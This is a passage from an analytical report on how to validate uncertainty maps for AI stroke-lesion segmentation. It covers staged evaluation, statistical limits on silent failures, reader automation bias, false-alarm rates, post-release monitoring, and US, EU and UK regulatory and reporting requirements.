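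Dice is a poor guide to which segmentation errors would change a clinical decision. Suppose a hospital's protocol calls for a second opinion before thrombectomy if the infarct exceeds 70 ml. A patient has an infarct of 74 ml, and the network marks 66 ml of it and nothing else. Dice is 0.94, but the measured volume is below the limit, so it wouldn't trigger the second opinion. In another patient, the network marks 12 ml of a 20 ml infarct. Dice is only 0.75, but the error doesn't affect the decision because both volumes are well below 70 ml.

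For triage, the system should therefore warn the doctor when the plausible range of volumes includes 70 ml. If the first patient's map flags 5 ml inside the mask and 9 ml outside it, the true volume could be anywhere from 61 to 75 ml, assuming all the errors are among the flagged voxels. Using a calibrated volume range would be safer than relying on this assumption.

In follow-up, the relevant error is the one in the difference between two measurements. If each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 ml, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$ = 4.2 ml. An apparent increase from 18 to 23 ml could easily be noise, since about a quarter of stable patients would show a change of at least 5 ml in either direction. But if the network leaves out the same faint rim both times, the two errors largely cancel, and a map that flags the rim on both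 scans will raise a needless warning.

The missed infarct in the running example measures 1.5 ml, so it would rarely move a patient across the 70 ml limit. It could still matter for preventing another stroke, because infarcts in areas supplied by different arteries can suggest that clots are coming from the heart. A developer who claims that the map protects against such errors has to count missed infarcts separately and state the minimum size counted.

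Delay also matters more in triage than in follow-up, where a 20-minute wait would make little difference. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes a study by Field and colleagues in which the time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by 15 minutes after a hospital introduced stroke-detection software. If an uncertainty warning makes the team wait 20 minutes for a specialist to check the mask, the patient starts treatment 5 minutes later than without the software. A triage warning should therefore accompany the alert instead of delaying it.

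### Six stages of evidence

Each stage below should begin only after the previous one has succeeded. The researchers should set the exact limits in advance, because they may be tempted to accept a disappointing result once a study has been paid for.

| Stage | Main outcome | Comparison | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the system | Stability of masks and warnings | Repeated runs and repeated scans of the same patients | Warnings change often enough to alter decisions |
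| Test old scans from several outside hospitals | Harmful errors flagged and not flagged | Simple controls that raise the same number of warnings | The map does no better than a control, or fails badly at one hospital |
| Run silently on new patients | Harmful errors among unflagged patients, missing outputs and delays | Expert review and the results on old scans | The possible error rate exceeds the agreed limit, or the output arrives too late |
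| Reader study | Harmful errors left after the reader has finished | Mask alone against mask plus map | Readers overlook more harmful errors with the map |
| Trial in patient care | Wrong treatment decisions, time to treatment and patients' recovery | Care with the mask alone against care with the mask plus map | Harm or delay exceeds the agreed limit |
| Monitor after release | Harmful errors in a random sample of unflagged patients | The rate at release | The rate exceeds an alarm limit |

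Locking the system means fixing the network, the uncertainty map, the threshold and how the map is displayed on screen. Monte Carlo dropout needs extra care because its passes are random. With 20 passes, the estimated standard deviation at a voxel has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2 \times 19}$, or 16%, if the outputs are normally distributed. A voxel close to the threshold may therefore be flagged in one run but not the next. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but reducing the error requires more passes.

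External testing should include hospitals that played no part in development. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites a study in which two of five networks failed to keep their sensitivity above 80% on outside data. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, suggests in draft guidance from January 2025 that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation.

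In the same guidance, the FDA warns about quality filters that discard difficult scans. Suppose a filter rejects 40 of 500 scans, and the map leaves 5 harmful errors unflagged in the other 460, a rate of 1.1% among accepted scans. The FDA recommends a worst-case analysis that counts every rejected scan as a failure, which raises the rate to 45 out of 500, or 9%. This probably overstates the harm if a radiologist reads every rejected scan promptly, but it shows how much the result depends on the filter.

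In silent running, the software processes every new patient's scan, including those of patients whom researchers tend to leave out of curated datasets, but the treating doctors see none of its output. Silent running can also reveal practical failures, such as a map that takes 12 minutes to compute when doctors make the decision in 10. The researchers need a rule for alerting the treating team when the software finds an infarct that the clinical report missed.

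### What 300 patients without a harmful error can show

Suppose the silent study includes 300 unflagged patients, and experts find no harmful error in any of them. If the true rate is $p$ and patients are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} = 0.0099$$

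A rate of about 1% is therefore still compatible with the result. In a stroke service with 5,000 unflagged patients a year, that would be 50 patients. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of patients:

| Unflagged patients, none with a harmful error | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits are one-sided. According to the FDA's draft, device studies usually use a two-sided 95% interval, which has an upper limit of 1.2% for 300 patients. One harmful error would raise the one-sided limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

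Even a test on 300 patients may provide little evidence about the error that matters. If one in ten stroke patients has a separate small infarct, only about 30 of the 300 have one that could be missed. Even if none of those 30 infarcts is missed, the network and the map could still both miss the second infarct in as many as 9.5% of such patients. The same problem arises if the 300 patients come equally from three hospitals, because the limit for each hospital is then 3%.

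The study also needs to enrol more than 300 patients to obtain 300 unflagged ones. If the map flags 20% of patients, the study needs about 375. Experts must examine all the unflagged scans as carefully as the flagged ones, preferably without knowing which are which. If they examine only flagged scans, they can't find silent failures.

### How readers respond when the software misses something

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn’t know." An uncertainty map is an obvious response, but it creates a new risk because a reader may treat the absence of a warning as evidence that the scan is fine.

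Mammography provides the clearest recent evidence of this risk. In a study in the journal *Radiology*, radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the set included 14 cases in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. Eye tracking also showed that readers looked at the cancers less often and more briefly.

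The study didn't test uncertainty maps, but the same behaviour could make a map harmful even if all its warnings are correct. Suppose readers who see only the stroke mask find 60% of the infarcts that the network missed. With the map, they find 90% of the missed infarcts that it flags but only 40% of those it doesn't. If the map flags 30% of the missed infarcts, readers find

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.55$$

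of them in total, which is worse than 60%. With these figures, the map has to flag more than 40% of the missed infarcts before it helps at all. The assumed fall from 60% to 40% is also smaller than the fall in the mammography study.

Existing studies don't show whether uncertainty overlays help physicians catch more errors. Duan and colleagues found that an overlay increased physicians' trust in spinal MRI masks and sped up review, but they didn't measure whether it had this effect. Each physician saw each of the 30 cases only once, half of them with the overlay, so the study couldn't compare a physician's readings of the same case with and without it. The overlay succeeded in four of the five obvious failures, but with so few cases the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 38% to 96%.

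Trust increased most among the least experienced physicians, by 0.9 points on a five-point scale for residents and 0.4 for associate chief physicians. There were only three physicians at each level, so the difference may not generalize. If it does, the physicians whose trust rises most may also be the least able to tell when it is misplaced. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* suggests that expertise may protect readers against persuasive but wrong explanations from language models. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that in breast imaging, radiologists often followed wrong recommendations that seemed confident.

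Readers can also ignore good advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, found that participants followed correct advice in only 10% of the cases where their first answer was wrong. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of cases. One possible reason for the contrast with mammography is that the dermatologists had committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

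The intended use therefore includes whether clinicians read the scan before seeing the AI's output. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) tried both orders with prostate MRI. In the first session, clinicians made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction. In a later session, they saw the prediction immediately, but they had also been given statistics on their own and the AI's earlier performance, so the design can't isolate the effect of the order. For a stroke map, reading the scan first may protect against over-reliance, but it takes time that a triage team may not have.

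### False alarms in ordinary use

A map that performs well in a study can produce mostly false alarms in a clinic where bad masks are rarer. Duan and colleagues' patient-level threshold detected 84.3% of unreliable masks and wrongly flagged 20.4% of reliable ones. They report that 71.2% of warnings were correct, which implies that about 37% of the masks were unreliable. (The figure of 84.3% can't be a simple share of the study's 50 external patients, so all these percentages are best treated as approximate.)

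If a better segmentation network produces fewer unreliable masks, a smaller share of the map's warnings will be correct, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. For example, if only 5% of masks are unreliable, then among 1,000 patients the map flags about 42 of the 50 bad masks and 194 of the 950 good ones, so only 18% of its warnings are correct.

Clinicians tend to respond less to alerts after seeing many false ones. A study with 30 cases per reader can't measure this effect, especially if researchers deliberately included many failures. Silent running can at least estimate how many alarms a doctor would receive per shift, and the later trial should check whether doctors still open the map after several months.

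Duan and colleagues suggest that cases below the threshold could go straight to automated reporting. In their study, 89.5% of these cases had reliable masks (95% interval 72.8% to 96.3%), so about one unflagged mask in ten was unreliable. That seems far too many if nobody checks the results. They also excluded 34 patients with severe metal artefacts and 18 with very small lesion masks, and a clinic would still have to deal with such patients.

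### What a reader study should count

A good reader study would compare the mask alone with the mask plus the map, using the same readers and scans. Readers would see the two versions in random order, several weeks apart, to reduce the effect of memory. The scans should include four groups: good masks with and without a false alarm, and masks with harmful errors, with and without a warning. Researchers need to deliberately include enough unflagged errors, because a random sample would contain very few.

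Studies should then count corrections and new mistakes separately. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, inexperienced readers using AI corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases but abandoned a right one in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. Reporting only the net gain would hide the patients whom the AI made worse off.

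Reader confidence is a weaker outcome. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings after seeing the AI's output but changed their classification in only 9.7%. No control group reread the images without AI, so looking again may have caused some of the change. A study of uncertainty maps in stroke imaging should measure confidence only alongside accuracy, since greater confidence in a wrong mask is harmful.

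Some evidence suggests that uncertainty can help decide whether AI or radiologists should read a scan. In a breast-screening study presented by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, AI read an exam alone if its result was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The uncertainty measure was the entropy of the average probability of cancer in one region, according to AuntMinnie. The AI's result was certain for 38% of exams. Its AUC was 0.96 on those exams and 0.87 on the others. Cancer detection was 6.6 per 1,000 women under this rule and 6.7 under standard double reading.

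This is encouraging for referral, but the prospective study was still being planned. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have uncertain results, so the average reduction in workload doesn't apply equally to all patients. The findings also aren't direct evidence about voxel maps, because the measure was used to refer whole exams.

### What stroke evaluations have measured

Stroke software is already in clinical use, but published evaluations mostly look at how well it detects blocked arteries and how quickly patients are treated. In *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, 21 clinicians from the UK's National Health Service read 20 cases with and without a program called e-CTA. With the program, they were better at detecting large blockages and read the cases faster, but their diagnoses didn't change significantly. The cases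 included only ten blocked arteries, too few to reveal rare failures.

*The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 84 patients treated before a hospital introduced Viz LVO with 138 treated afterwards. The time from arrival to the start of the procedure was shorter after the introduction. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software. More importantly for safety, the study included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it would have left out any patient who went untreated because the software missed a blockage.

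*Non-Contrast Computed Tomography-Based Triage and Notification for Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke* also found shorter treatment times and better clinical outcomes after a hospital introduced a different program. The researchers matched patients before and after the change by age, sex, stroke severity and time to arrival. Matching makes the groups more similar, but other changes in care over the same period could still have contributed to the results.

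None of these studies compared a prediction alone with a prediction plus an uncertainty output. No prospective stroke study appears to have done so either. There is evidence that AI alerts can speed up treatment, but it doesn't show that adding an uncertainty map would preserve that gain or make the alerts safer.

The trial that is still missing would show doctors the mask for every patient but the uncertainty map for only half of the patients. If individual patients were randomised, the same doctors would work in both groups and might carry habits from one to the other. Randomising whole hospitals or weeks reduces this problem but requires more patients.

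Even the simpler design would be large. Suppose harmful treatment errors occur in 2% of patients with the mask alone and 1% with the map. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the trial needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.01 \times 0.99)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

patients in each group. A smaller trial could still measure delays and how often doctors act on warnings, but it would probably be too small to show that the map prevents harm.

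### Monitoring after release

A hospital that reviews only flagged patients will never learn how many errors the map misses, so it also needs an expert to review a random sample of unflagged scans. If it audits 5% of 2,000 unflagged patients a year, the expert sees 100. The audit would find about one error a year at a harmful-error rate of 1%, and about three at 3%. These counts are too close to tell the two rates apart reliably, so hospitals should pool their audits.

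The share of patients who receive a warning can change much sooner. Suppose a hospital scans 50 patients a week and the map normally flags 20% of them. After a scanner upgrade, it flags 35%. The weekly share has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points, so the increase is detectable within a week or two. A steady share does not show that the network is still accurate, because the network can make more errors with low uncertainty, which trigger no warnings.

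The hospital also needs a plan for when the numbers get worse. It could hide the map, send every mask for review or turn off the software altogether, and the protocol should name who decides. Changing the threshold or retraining the network creates a new version, which needs fresh testing. In the US, a manufacturer can seek authorisation in advance for specified changes, as described in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

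### What regulators require and recommend

No rule in the US, the EU or the UK appears to require a voxel-wise uncertainty map. Manufacturers must by law show that a device is safe and performs as intended, and this duty would cover a map if the device included one. Most of the specific advice about uncertainty is non-binding.

The FDA's January 2025 guidance is the most detailed of these documents, but it is still a draft. In October 2026, Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months. The draft recommends that manufacturers:

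- provide information on the uncertainty of the device's outputs, for which studies of repeated measurements can help;
- describe the uncertainty in the reference standard and how much clinicians disagree;
- explain how they chose thresholds and whether they calibrated the outputs;
- give confidence intervals for performance;
- describe the statistical confidence of predictions in the public summary, where applicable;
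- test visualisations with the intended users, because badly designed ones could mislead them.

The last recommendation applies directly to uncertainty maps. According to the draft, reader studies typically serve as the main evidence of performance for software that helps clinicians interpret images. None of this sets a minimum error AUROC or a maximum rate of silent failures.

US regulations already require manufacturers to validate a device's design and to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. They generally do not require a performance monitoring plan for devices that reach the market through the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an existing device. The FDA can require such a plan for some new device types, or as a condition of approving devices that need full premarket approval.

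A map from a generative model may raise further regulatory questions. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about how it should regulate generative AI in medical devices. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. By that logic, a map is riskier when unflagged scans skip human review than when it is overlaid on scans that a radiologist reads anyway. The discussion paper creates no duties, and it isn't clear that it would cover a model used only to produce uncertainty values.

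In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires devices with a measuring function to be accurate enough for their purpose, and manufacturers must state the limits of that accuracy. This duty is the most relevant to follow-up volumes. The AI Act, as published in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and design it so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output and stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much. These duties concern the performance and use of the whole system and don't require an uncertainty map.

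The timing has since changed. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but kept its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announcement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, lists the law as applying in part now and taking full effect in 2028. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that the 2024 wording is unchanged or that every duty in it already applies to its device.

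In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Rules in force in Great Britain since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices after release and report serious incidents. The MHRA's guidance on machine learning includes principles published jointly with US and Canadian regulators. One of them recommends testing how the human and the AI perform together, which supports a reader study but doesn't specify how to test uncertainty. Rules for generative AI were still under discussion in October 2026, when British and American officials spoke about them at an industry conference (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*).

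### What the reporting standards ask

Reporting standards list what researchers should include in a paper. Journals may require authors to follow them, but the standards aren't laws. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, DECIDE-AI covers early use in patient care, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials.

| Standard | Relevant information to report | Application to an uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
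| STARD-AI, which extends the earlier STARD standard | Confidence intervals and the handling of indeterminate results | Include flagged and rejected scans in the results |
| DECIDE-AI | How users saw the outputs, how often they agreed with them, and how researchers defined and found significant errors | Show the actual overlay and report what readers did with it |
| CONSORT-AI | The software version, how its output contributed to decisions, and any analysis of its errors | Give the locked threshold and the action after each warning |

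How a paper handles indeterminate results matters most for the accuracy it reports. In the earlier risk-coverage example, leaving out the 200 referred patients would raise the share of good masks from 90% to 96.25% without any change to the network. A paper should report both figures and what happened to the referred patients.

None of the three standards requires researchers to show that a voxel-wise uncertainty map matches the network's errors, so researchers have to add that comparison to their own protocol.
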